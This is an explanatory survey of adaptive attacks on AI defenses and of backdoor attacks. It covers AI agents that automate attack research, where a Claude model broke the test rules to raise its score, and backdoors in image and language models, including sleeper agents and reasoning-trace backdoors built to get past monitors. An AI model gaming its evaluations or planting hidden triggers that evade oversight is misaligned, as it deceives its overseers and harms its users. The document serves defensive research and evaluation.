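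In the early results, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the version published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Opus 4 performed similarly on the exercises, breaking 75% and 79%, but they broke 13% and 30% of the real defenses. Results on tidy exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can test a real defense.

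Some of the real defenses already had published breaks, which an agent might have memorized. But in the first version of the study, giving the agents the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve their results, so memory probably explains little of their success. The agents seem to have struggled with turning an idea into working code.

In 2026, agents also began to improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and results of 33 published gradient attacks on language models. In each round, the model proposed a new method, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the result. Each run lasted about 100 rounds.

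One target was an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best existing attack succeeded on 48% of these, while the best methods from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. In another experiment, the agent practiced by making three unrelated models print random text. The best resulting method succeeded on all 50 test cases against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. An attack in this experiment only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent take a harmful action.

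Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. The agent did far worse when it started with only one published attack, even though it had internet access. The second experiment is also closer to a better standardized attack than to an adaptive one, since the agent never saw Meta-SecAlign while developing the method.

The agents sometimes cheated. After one run stopped making real progress, Claude used a longer attack text than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. This raised its score on the practice request but didn't improve the attack on new ones. Anyone who tests with an agent therefore needs to check its attacks on targets the agent hasn't seen, just as they would check a defense.

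*Claudini* proposes that surviving such an agent should be the minimum requirement for any new defense. That is reasonable when the tester has the model's weights, because the test now takes few resources. If each of the 100 rounds in the random-text experiment used the full allowance of 10^17 operations on each of five practice targets, the total would be 5 × 10^19 operations. A single high-end AI chip running at a third of its peak speed could do that in about two days, not counting what it takes to run the agent. By comparison, an expert may need days for one defense.

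Because an agent can now run an adaptive attack with few resources, a sceptic can reasonably expect a defense's inventor to run one and publish the agent's code and full record, so that others can repeat the test with a newer model. But a defense that survives a weak agent may still fail against a stronger one. The agents in *Claudini* need gradients, so they can't test a system that the public can only query. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar loop for such systems, in which an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps the changes that raise the program's score.

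Testing a defense with several different attackers also makes the evidence more convincing. *Adaptive Adversaries* uses language models to attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attack success rate was at most 1% when only the attacker's first message counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could learn from the answers. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. A company that tests its defense with only the strongest available attacker could therefore miss more than half of the successful attacks that three would find.

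## How did earlier backdoor defenses fare?

Most earlier backdoor defenses stopped the backdoors they were tested on but failed against attackers who knew how the defense worked. Each defense assumes that backdoors leave a particular trace, and an attacker who learns what that trace is can try to plant a backdoor that doesn't leave it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defense needs such an assumption, because without one the problem has no definite answer. For example, if every training picture with a certain watermark is labeled "horse", nobody can tell from the pictures alone whether an attacker added the watermark or one photographer took all the horse pictures.

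### Planting a backdoor

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reproduced BadNets on four image tasks. BadNets is the best-known way to plant a backdoor by doctoring training images. When 10% to 20% of the training images carried a white square and the attacker's label, adding the square to an image made the model predict that label at least 97% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

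An attacker who controls the training itself has more options. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, hid their attack in the code that computes the loss. Training then minimizes:

loss = α₀ × (error on ordinary inputs) + α₁ × (error on inputs with the trigger) + α₂ × (signs of a backdoor)

For inputs with the trigger, any output other than the one the attacker chose counts as an error. The last term measures whatever property a known defense checks for, so the network learns the backdoor and how to hide it at the same time. Attackers on image detectors similarly added the detector's score to their search, but here the search changes the network's weights rather than the image.

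### Small triggers

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, assumes that the trigger is small. If a white square turns any picture into a "teapot", a small patch is enough to move every picture to that label, while moving every picture to "cat" should take a much larger one. For each label, the defense uses gradients to search for the smallest patch that moves more than 99% of a set of clean pictures to that label. It then checks whether any patch is unusually small:

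anomaly index = (median size − size of this patch) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Suppose the median patch covers 80 pixels, the median distance from that size is 10 pixels, and the patch for "teapot" covers 12. The index is then 68/14.8, or about 4.6. Wang and colleagues treat anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. With this test, they identified all six backdoored models and flagged none of the matching clean ones.

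They also tested the assumption. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the index fell below the threshold once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels had triggers, because a small patch was then no longer unusual. The search still recovered those triggers, so a person looking through them could have noticed the problem.

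*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an attacker can evade Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits by enlarging the trigger or by giving up 10% to 30% of the attack's success. The weaker backdoor probably evades detection because the defense looks for a patch that works on nearly every picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used their third loss term to make the recovered patch as large as one recovered from a clean model.

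### Odd words

In text, the trigger is often a rare word or meaningless string such as "cf", and a defense called ONION assumes that it will read oddly. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes how ONION uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. It deletes one word at a time and computes:

suspicion of a word = perplexity of the text − perplexity without that word

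If "The film was cf a quiet delight" has a perplexity of 300 and the same sentence without "cf" has a perplexity of 60, "cf" gets a suspicion score of 240, and ONION removes it.

*BadPre* (2021) gets around ONION by placing two trigger words side by side. Deleting either one leaves a sentence that still reads oddly, so the perplexity changes less. ONION usually removed only one of the two, and most of the resulting sentences still activated the backdoor, even with a threshold so strict that it might remove many normal words. *UOR* (2023) also resisted ONION by repeating trigger words, and suggests the same explanation.

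An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without odd words. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. The attacker paraphrases a text into a certain grammatical form, so removing any single word would not stop the attack.

### Clusters inside the model

A neural network turns a picture into a list of internal numbers, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. A cat with a white square and a real teapot may both get the label "teapot", but their internal numbers usually differ a lot. Researchers call this latent separation. Defenses based on it train a network on the suspect data, compare the internal numbers of pictures that share a label, discard the pictures whose numbers stand apart, and train a new network on the rest.

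Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who controls the training. They added a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell from the internal numbers whether a picture has the trigger. The classifier then minimizes:

classification loss − λ × discriminator's loss

The two networks train together, so whenever the discriminator finds a difference, the classifier learns to remove it. The table gives the attack success rate on pictures with the trigger after the defender has filtered the data and retrained. The ranges cover two network designs and two collections of pictures.

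| Defense | Ordinary backdoor | Adaptive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, which removes outliers | 0.0% to 1.5% | 89.9% to 97.3% |
| Activation clustering, which removes one of two groups | 0.0% to 1.9% | 74.3% to 96.2% |

In one CIFAR-10 test, the spectral defense left only 54 of 2,241 poisoned images in the data when the backdoor was ordinary, but 1,050 when it was adaptive. Those 1,050 images were enough to plant the backdoor again in the new network.

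This attack works because the defender inspects a network that the attacker has trained. A defender who has the data could train a fresh network, which would not be optimized to hide the difference. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, therefore gave the attacker control over only a few training pictures.

Their attack makes two changes to an ordinary one. First, some of the pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with what the picture shows. This blurs the separation between poisoned and clean pictures but also weakens the backdoor. Second, to compensate, the attacker trains the network on faint or partial versions of the trigger and uses the full trigger to activate the backdoor later. The partial versions also vary from picture to picture, which makes the poisoned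 pictures less likely to form a cluster.

The tests used CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled pictures among 50,000. The table shows the results for SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defenses tested. A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole picture.

| Attack | Success without a defense | Mislabelled pictures removed | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
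| Ordinary blended trigger | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive patches | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Adaptive blended trigger | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

SPECTRE also removed nearly all the poison from four other published attacks, so it would have looked almost perfect in a test on all six. The other three defenses were weaker. The ordinary blended attack, which dates from 2017 and predates all three, still succeeded 59% to 88% of the time after they had cleaned the data.

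The adaptive attack needs both changes. When Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labelled pictures from the blended version, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. When they used the same full trigger throughout, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time, even without a defense. The attack also has to stay small, since its disguise began to fail at around 1,000 mislabelled pictures. An observer who knew which pictures were poisoned could still see some difference between the model's internal numbers for poisoned and clean pictures, so a better defense of this type may be possible.

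### Fine-tuning on clean data

A user who downloads a suspect model can train it further on clean data to try to remove any backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this with one pass through a clean sample, and the four backdoors planted with BadNets still worked at least 93% of the time. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it.

Clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 11% and 0% on two face-recognition models backdoored by another method, Trojan Attack, which ties the trigger to particular neurons. A test on those two models alone would have made clean fine-tuning look excellent. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled data that included the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse brought attack success below 7% on all six models, but this works only if the defender can recover the trigger.

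In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) combined fine-tuning with pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. They recommended both because an attacker can train a backdoor to survive pruning. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the traffic-sign model's accuracy on clean inputs.

An attacker who supplies the weights can block fine-tuning altogether, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient training. The new network stores its weights redundantly enough that a small change to any one of them doesn't affect the output, so every gradient is zero. But a user who noticed that the weights never changed would have good reason to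 be suspicious.

The best-known result of this kind for chatbots is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This behavior survived further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some tests, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often without it and looked safer than they were.

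A few months later, some of the same researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The classifier relied on latent separation, which nobody had trained those models to hide, so the result doesn't show how well such a classifier would work against an attacker like Tan and Shokri's.

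### Detectors tuned to default settings

These attackers all designed their attacks to defeat a particular kind of defense. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that an attacker may not need to. They tested three detectors that check a finished language model for a backdoor. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to search for words that would push clean texts to one label, much as Neural Cleanse searches for patches. The third, which they call Meta Classifier, is trained on 100 example models, half of them backdoored, to recognize a backdoor from simple statistics of each layer's weights.

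On 140 models from the public TrojAI benchmark, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones. Although one competition based on the benchmark has 420 language models and 197 different trigger phrases, its creators drew the training settings from typical values, which suit someone who wants an effective backdoor quickly. A real attacker has to train the model only once and may care more about avoiding detection.

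Yan and colleagues therefore changed how intensely the model learned the backdoor. In conservative training, they used a sixth as much poisoned data as in their moderate setting, took smaller steps and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. In aggressive training, they took larger steps and kept training long after that point. Each method made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of detector, trigger and dataset. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on backdoored hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0%.

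Detectors fail for different reasons. After conservative training, a detector that searches for the trigger may still find it, but the model responds too weakly for it to stand out. In one example, the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so the gradient nearby contains almost no information, as in a defense that masks its gradients, except that here the masking benefits the attacker. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the models Meta Classifier was trained on.

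This is the clearest case of defenses tuned to a fixed distribution of attacks. The attacker in these tests evaded the detectors by moving two settings outside the benchmark's usual range, without using the detectors' scores, following their gradients or inventing a new kind of trigger. Nearly 200 trigger phrases did not help the detectors, because they varied the wording of the trigger and not those two settings.

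Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models that were themselves trained at a range of intensities. That should catch these backdoors, but an attacker could look for another setting those models don't include. The study tested one fairly small language model and two datasets, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. PICCOLO also caught almost none of the backdoors on one dataset even after moderate training, so intensity isn't the detectors' only weakness.

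### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that leaves no trace an efficient test could find, so looking for new traces will not always work. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank screening loan applications. The company can later tell any applicant which small changes to an application will get it approved.

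One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Testing the model therefore won't reveal the backdoor, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the check.

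Another type of backdoor withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The company training the network runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving mathematical problems whose difficulty some modern encryption depends on.

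Nobody has extended this proof to deep networks with ordinary training, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only poison data. It also rules out only detecting the backdoor, so the bank may still be able to disable it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself. It could also add noise to every application, as in randomized smoothing, which can neutralize the backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The construction that hides in the weights is also flawed in practice because it adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the vector.

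### Backdoor defense as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
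2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two cases look alike, and no defense would work.

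With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the permitted functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that these functions can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible they are. When ε is small enough, the result is:

best chance of winning = 1 − (a constant) × VC dimension × ε

The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that sample and checks its prediction for the input being tested. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most small samples miss it. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in ten million, the chance of error is around one in ten thousand, up to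 a constant factor.

This proves that some defenses work against every attacker in the game, including one who has read the method. The proof has much less bearing on practical models. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so ε would have to be tiny. The general method also takes exponential time, and real attackers choose their own triggers.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient methods. If the permitted functions are efficiently learnable, an efficient defense exists. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree an input ends up. But if the functions can be any reasonably sized circuit, no efficient defense works, again under cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the defender can't tell whether it treats one input specially. This result doesn't rule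 out an efficient defense for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such a scrambled circuit by itself.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who rely on poisoned labels can't get this kind of protection. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognize the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same training to recognize it too. Hiding a secret key in the trigger doesn't help. In experiments on four language models, both sides succeeded when the key was simple, and a key that was too hard for the defender to learn was also too hard for the attacker to install.

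The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser's do. The defender also needs inputs already labeled as triggers or harmless. These might come from red teaming or from investigating an attack, but a user who has just downloaded a model usually has none.

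## How does a backdoor work through a model's written reasoning?

A reasoning-trace backdoor is one that acts on the steps a language model writes before its answer, or that an attacker plants through such steps. In some of these attacks, the model writes a bad step and the answer follows from it. In others, the steps are sound but the answer contradicts them. In still others, poisoned reasoning about one subject changes what the model says about another. Earlier backdoor defenses mostly checked for odd words, small triggers or unusual weights. A defender who can read the reasoning has more evidence, but the right check depends on where the error is.

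### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks, "A shop sells four books at $6 each and refunds $4. How much money does it keep?" A model might write that 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 4 = 20, and then answer $20. If a trigger made the model add the step 20 × 2.1 = 42, it would answer $42 instead. Nothing in the question justifies the multiplication, but the model still uses the result as its answer.

Attackers can cause this with different kinds of access. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can edit a user's prompt, for example by running a prompt-writing service. In *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a developer puts hidden instructions into a customized chatbot and then offers it to the public. *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alter the model's weights. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun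 and colleagues, 2026), the attacker never touches the model and only publishes a training dataset in which some traces are poisoned.

| Attack | Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Models tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | User's prompt | Can edit the prompt | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 | 76.6% to 97.0%, by model |
| DarkMind | Chatbot's instructions | Can write the instructions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 | 71.4% to 87.5%, by arithmetic dataset |
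| ShadowCoT | Weights | Can train the model | Several language models | 94.4% |
| MirageBackdoor | Weights | Can train the model and publish it | Five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1.5 to 8 billion weights | 83.7% to 95.8%, by model |
| Thought-Transfer | Public training data | Can alter 1% of the traces | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion weights | 22% to 98%, by goal |

The rates are shares of test questions, but they can't be used to rank the attacks because each paper counts success differently. For example, DarkMind's figures cover only questions on which the trigger had already activated. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

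### Bad steps that lead to a bad answer

BadChain uses the worked examples that people often put in a prompt to show a model how to reason. The attacker changes some of them so that the reasoning for questions with the trigger ends in an extra step. In the arithmetic tests, this step multiplied the result by 2.1, as in the bookshop example. Xiang and colleagues found that the step was essential. In their tests, an older attack that changed the answers in the examples without adding a step succeeded at most 18.3% of the time.

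The main success rates count any response that includes the extra step, even if the model got the original problem wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one version of the attack made Llama 2 include the step 89.1% of the time, but the model reached the exact answer the attacker wanted only 6.7% of the time. For GPT-4 on grade-school problems, the figures were 99.7% and 90.3%. A capable model is a better target partly because it solves the rest of the problem correctly, so the extra step produces the answer the attacker wanted.

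Xiang and colleagues also tried two defenses that scramble the worked examples. On grade-school problems, shuffling the order of the steps cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, but it also lowered the model's normal accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps nearly eliminated the attack, but accuracy fell to 53.5% because the scrambled examples no longer showed the model how to reason.

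In DarkMind, the trigger can appear in the model's reasoning rather than in the user's question. In the bookshop problem, it could be the minus sign, which isn't in the question but appears when the model writes 24 − 4. A filter that checks only the question would therefore miss the trigger.

One version of DarkMind multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Once its trigger activated, it succeeded on 79.5% to 100% of grade-school problems, depending on the model, but on only 24.5% to 69.4% of multiple-choice algebra problems. For two other versions, any wrong answer counts as a success, so the model's ordinary mistakes can inflate their success rates. GPT-3.5 got 58% of the algebra problems wrong without any backdoor.

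Guo and colleagues found a defense that seemed promising. It detected an unusual mix of words in the backdoored chatbot's replies, which appeared because the chatbot wrote out its check for the trigger. But this was a side effect that an attacker could remove. When the researchers changed the hidden instructions so that the chatbot stopped writing out this check, the difference in wording almost disappeared, while the attack's success rate fell only from 67.2% to 64.5%.

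ShadowCoT trains the bad reasoning into the model by changing about 0.15% of its weights. Each training example contains a fluent reasoning trace with a subtle error, followed by the wrong answer it leads to. In the bookshop problem, the model might write that "the usual markup applies, so 20 × 2.1 = 42". Zhao and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time and, measured separately, took over the reasoning 88.4% of the time. The error is harder to notice than BadChain's because the model gives a reason for it, but a careful reader could still find it by comparing each step with the question.

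### Sound steps with a bad answer

Zeng and colleagues designed MirageBackdoor to get past monitors that read only a model's written reasoning. For example, when the trigger is present, the model still writes 24 − 4 = 20 but then answers $42. Poisoning 5% of the training examples was enough to install the backdoor. Further training on clean data lowered the attack's average success rate on the smallest model only from 95.8% to 92.1%.

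The researchers asked GPT-5 to judge whether the backdoored models' reasoning traces were sound. On the smallest model, 91% of MirageBackdoor's traces passed, compared with 43% for a version of BadChain that the researchers had adapted to work through training. On grade-school problems, the trigger changed the share of sound traces by about one percentage point or less on all five models.

The grader seems to have been lenient, though. Without the trigger, the smallest model answered 66.6% of the grade-school problems correctly, but GPT-5 passed 92% of its traces. Either the grader missed many errors, or the model often reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer even without the trigger. The paper presents one trace as clean although it misreads a problem about house prices in the same way as a rival attack's trace, which the paper calls detectable. The results therefore show that the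 trigger leaves the reasoning about as good as it was, which is enough to defeat a monitor that looks for a change.

A detector that examined the model's internal numbers did no better, flagging 10.5% of responses from the backdoored model and 10.0% from a clean one. But it covered only the part of the response where the model writes its reasoning trace, and this backdoor acts after that.

### Which check finds which backdoor?

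For the bookshop problem, a checker would see the following:

| Backdoor | End of the trace | Answer | Are the steps sound? | Does the answer match the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 − 4 = 20 | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| BadChain, DarkMind or ShadowCoT | 20 × 2.1 = 42 | $42 | No | Yes |
| MirageBackdoor | 24 − 4 = 20 | $42 | Yes | No |

Checking only the steps can catch the unjustified multiplication but misses MirageBackdoor. Checking whether the answer contradicts the trace can catch MirageBackdoor, but it misses the other three because their answers follow from their traces. An attacker who knows that a defender uses only one of these checks can choose a backdoor that passes it.

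Zeng and colleagues tested the contradiction check too, with GPT-5 comparing each trace with its answer. As expected, it was useless against BadChain, flagging 38.4% of the backdoored responses and 37.1% of harmless ones. It did only slightly better against MirageBackdoor, with averages of 48.6% and 38.9%, and the results varied widely between datasets:

| Questions | MirageBackdoor responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
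|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 80.3% | 49.2% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | 46.2% | 47.3% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 5.7% | 5.3% |

The paper says the check works well on structured mathematics, but its figures show a clear benefit only for common-sense questions. The arithmetic result is surprising because contradictory numbers should be easy to find. In the house-price example, the trace ends with a profit of $75,000, but the answer is $140,000. A short program could catch that by comparing the last number in the trace with the answer, so the 5.7% probably reflects how this check worked more than what such checks can achieve.

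Zeng and colleagues accept that comparing the trace with the answer could expose their attack in theory, but consider it too slow and expensive for everyday use. In their test, the comparison added 31% to the running time and cost about $4.16 for 1,300 responses, or a third of a cent each. That seems affordable where a wrong answer would do a lot of harm, but the false alarms are a more serious objection.

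### Poisoned reasoning that affects another task

Thought-Transfer shows that checking training examples for correct answers can miss an attack. Suppose the bookshop problem is part of a public dataset. The attacker leaves the question and the $20 answer unchanged but adds an aside to the trace, for example that travel-time estimates always need multiplying by 2.1. A model trained on a few such examples might still solve bookshop problems correctly but multiply its estimate by 2.1 when a user asks how long a journey will take.

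Chaudhari and colleagues altered the traces of ten chemistry problems in a dataset of 1,000 examples. They then trained the 14-billion-weight Qwen model on the dataset and asked it 100 new questions about the target subject. For one goal, the model recommended an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of its answers. For another, it recommended a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, in 69% of answers about online privacy. Teaching the model false ideas was harder. It repeated an error about a basic chemistry concept 43% of the time and exaggerated the anonymity that VPNs provide 22% of the time. The highest rate, 98%, came from a test with 200 altered examples among 20,000, in which the model learned to use the wrong software library in its code.

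The textbook recommendation never appeared in answers on unrelated subjects, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. Users also have a reason to adopt the poisoned data, because training on it in the VPN test raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 78.0% to 88.2%. The improvement presumably comes from the many good traces, since the scores barely changed with the amount of poison.

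The altered traces mention the target subject, so a defender who knew to look for VPNs in chemistry problems could find them. Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces to test two filters that don't need this knowledge. The first removes traces with high perplexity, the measure of surprise that ONION uses to find odd words. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, so the filter did slightly worse than removing traces at random.

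The second filter was a grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated the consistency of each trace from 1 to 10. When the attacker attached a second piece of reasoning to the first, the grader removed 41% of the poisoned traces along with 14% of the clean ones. When a language model had blended the two pieces, the grader removed only 18% of the poisoned traces for the same loss of clean ones, and just 4% when that loss was limited to 2%. Blended traces were easier to spot when the two pieces covered unrelated subjects.

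In a dataset with 10 poisoned traces and 990 clean ones, the filter that removes 14% of clean traces would discard about 139 good examples and leave about eight of the ten blended traces. Good reasoning often includes detours and false starts, so a grader that looks for unexpected turns will flag a lot of it. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with a different grader and attack in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. Their grader, DeepSeek-R1, flagged 63.8% of the traces in one poisoned set, but also 43.9% of harmless traces.

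### When the answer ignores the poisoned trace

Foerster and colleagues found a setting in which poison often reached a model's reasoning trace but seldom its answer. By contrast, the attacks described so far make poisoned reasoning look easy to plant, especially in capable models. BadChain worked best on GPT-4, DarkMind generally worked best on o1, and Thought-Transfer worked better on larger models than on smaller ones.

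They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and up to 210 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples had correct questions and answers, but their traces switched to a different problem partway through, as if reasoning about the bookshop had turned into reasoning about cinema tickets. The attack was meant to make the model answer the wrong problem. With 210 poisoned examples, 63.75% of the traces ended on a wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers did. In the most successful variant, 19.25% of the answers were poisoned.

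In only 17 of 680 responses, the trace explicitly identified the changed question and returned to the original. More often, the trace worked on the wrong problem to the end, and the answer then addressed the right one without mentioning the change. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the marker between the trace and the answer had become a kind of switch, with poisoned reasoning before it and normal reasoning after it.

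As Foerster and colleagues acknowledge, the training itself may have taught the model to ignore the derailed part of a trace, because every poisoned example showed a derailed trace followed by a correct answer. When they put wrong answers in the training examples for one of the three switches between problems, the share of poisoned answers for that switch rose to 84%, while the average for the other two stayed at 14%. The robustness they found therefore seems to depend on the attacker leaving the training answers correct. It offers little reassurance against ShadowCoT, which poisons both the trace and the answer.

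Thought-Transfer also leaves the training answers correct, yet it succeeded far more often. Four researchers worked on both studies, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The attackers' goals probably matter more. A mathematics problem has one right answer, which the training examples reinforce, while a question about online privacy can be answered in many ways, including by recommending a product. Thought-Transfer's results fit this explanation, since it succeeded less often at planting false ideas than at planting advertisements.

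Longer reasoning protected the model against the false ideas only up to a point. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the limit on its reasoning from 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), the attack's success fell by 12%, but it rose again when they allowed 4,096 or more.

### Faithfulness helps and hurts both sides

A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, but many traces are unfaithful. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chen and others put hints in two models' prompts and checked whether the traces mentioned them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its trace 59% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 81% of the time, even when the hint had influenced the model. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

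An attacker who plants a bad step needs the model's answer to depend on the trace. If the model works out the $20 independently, the planted step 20 × 2.1 = 42 may confuse the reader but won't change the answer. Limited faithfulness therefore weakens these attacks, but it also makes MirageBackdoor possible, because that attack needs a model whose answer can differ from its written reasoning.

Because faithfulness is limited, a sound trace is weak evidence of a sound answer, and a bad trace is hard to interpret. In one test by Foerster and colleagues, 63.75% of traces and 14% of answers were poisoned, so at most 22% of the poisoned traces can have led to a poisoned answer. Even a perfect check of the steps would therefore mostly flag responses whose answers weren't poisoned. Those flags would still help someone decide whether to keep using the model, but they would be much less useful for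 deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Correcting the bad step might not help either, because a corrected trace can protect the answer only if the model uses it.

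## Can a model be trained to reject poisoned reasoning?

Training can teach a model to reject poisoned reasoning that resembles its training examples. In the best result so far, a defense called Critical-CoT cut the attack success rate from above 80% to below 1%. But its developers tested it with the same kinds of trigger they had used in training and report no attack designed to get past it. Earlier such defenses either stopped far fewer attacks or made the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

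### Asking for contradictions

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, designed a defense for people who can only send queries to a model. They assume that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer, so making the model reason should expose it. The defense has two stages:

1. The user adds a worked example that shows the model how to interpret a question, assess each option and then choose.
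2. The user, or a language model, looks for three warning signs. The new answer may differ from the model's original answer, the reasoning may contradict the original answer, or the reasoning may mention a trigger or a special rule.

The attacker can add instructions and examples to the prompt but can't change the model. In the main tests, hidden instructions told the model to choose option C whenever the question contained "cf", and to conceal this rule. When GPT-4 was used to look for the warning signs, the defense flagged 86% to 95% of the triggered questions put to GPT-4, depending on the dataset, and 72% to 87% of those put to three other models. On algebra problems, it also flagged 57% of harmless questions for GPT-4 and a higher share for the other models. Models often get such problems wrong, and a model that changes its answer after thinking again looks like one with a backdoor.

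BadChain violates the assumption behind this defense, because its wrong answer follows from its reasoning. Li and colleagues present it as an adaptive attack by someone who knows about the defense. They wrote new malicious prompts for the test, but the BadChain method came out five months before their defense, so it is better described as a well-chosen existing attack. The defense caught 77% of grade-school problems containing the trigger on GPT-4o and 67% on Google's Gemini. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, it caught 52% on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. It almost never flagged harmless questions in these tests.

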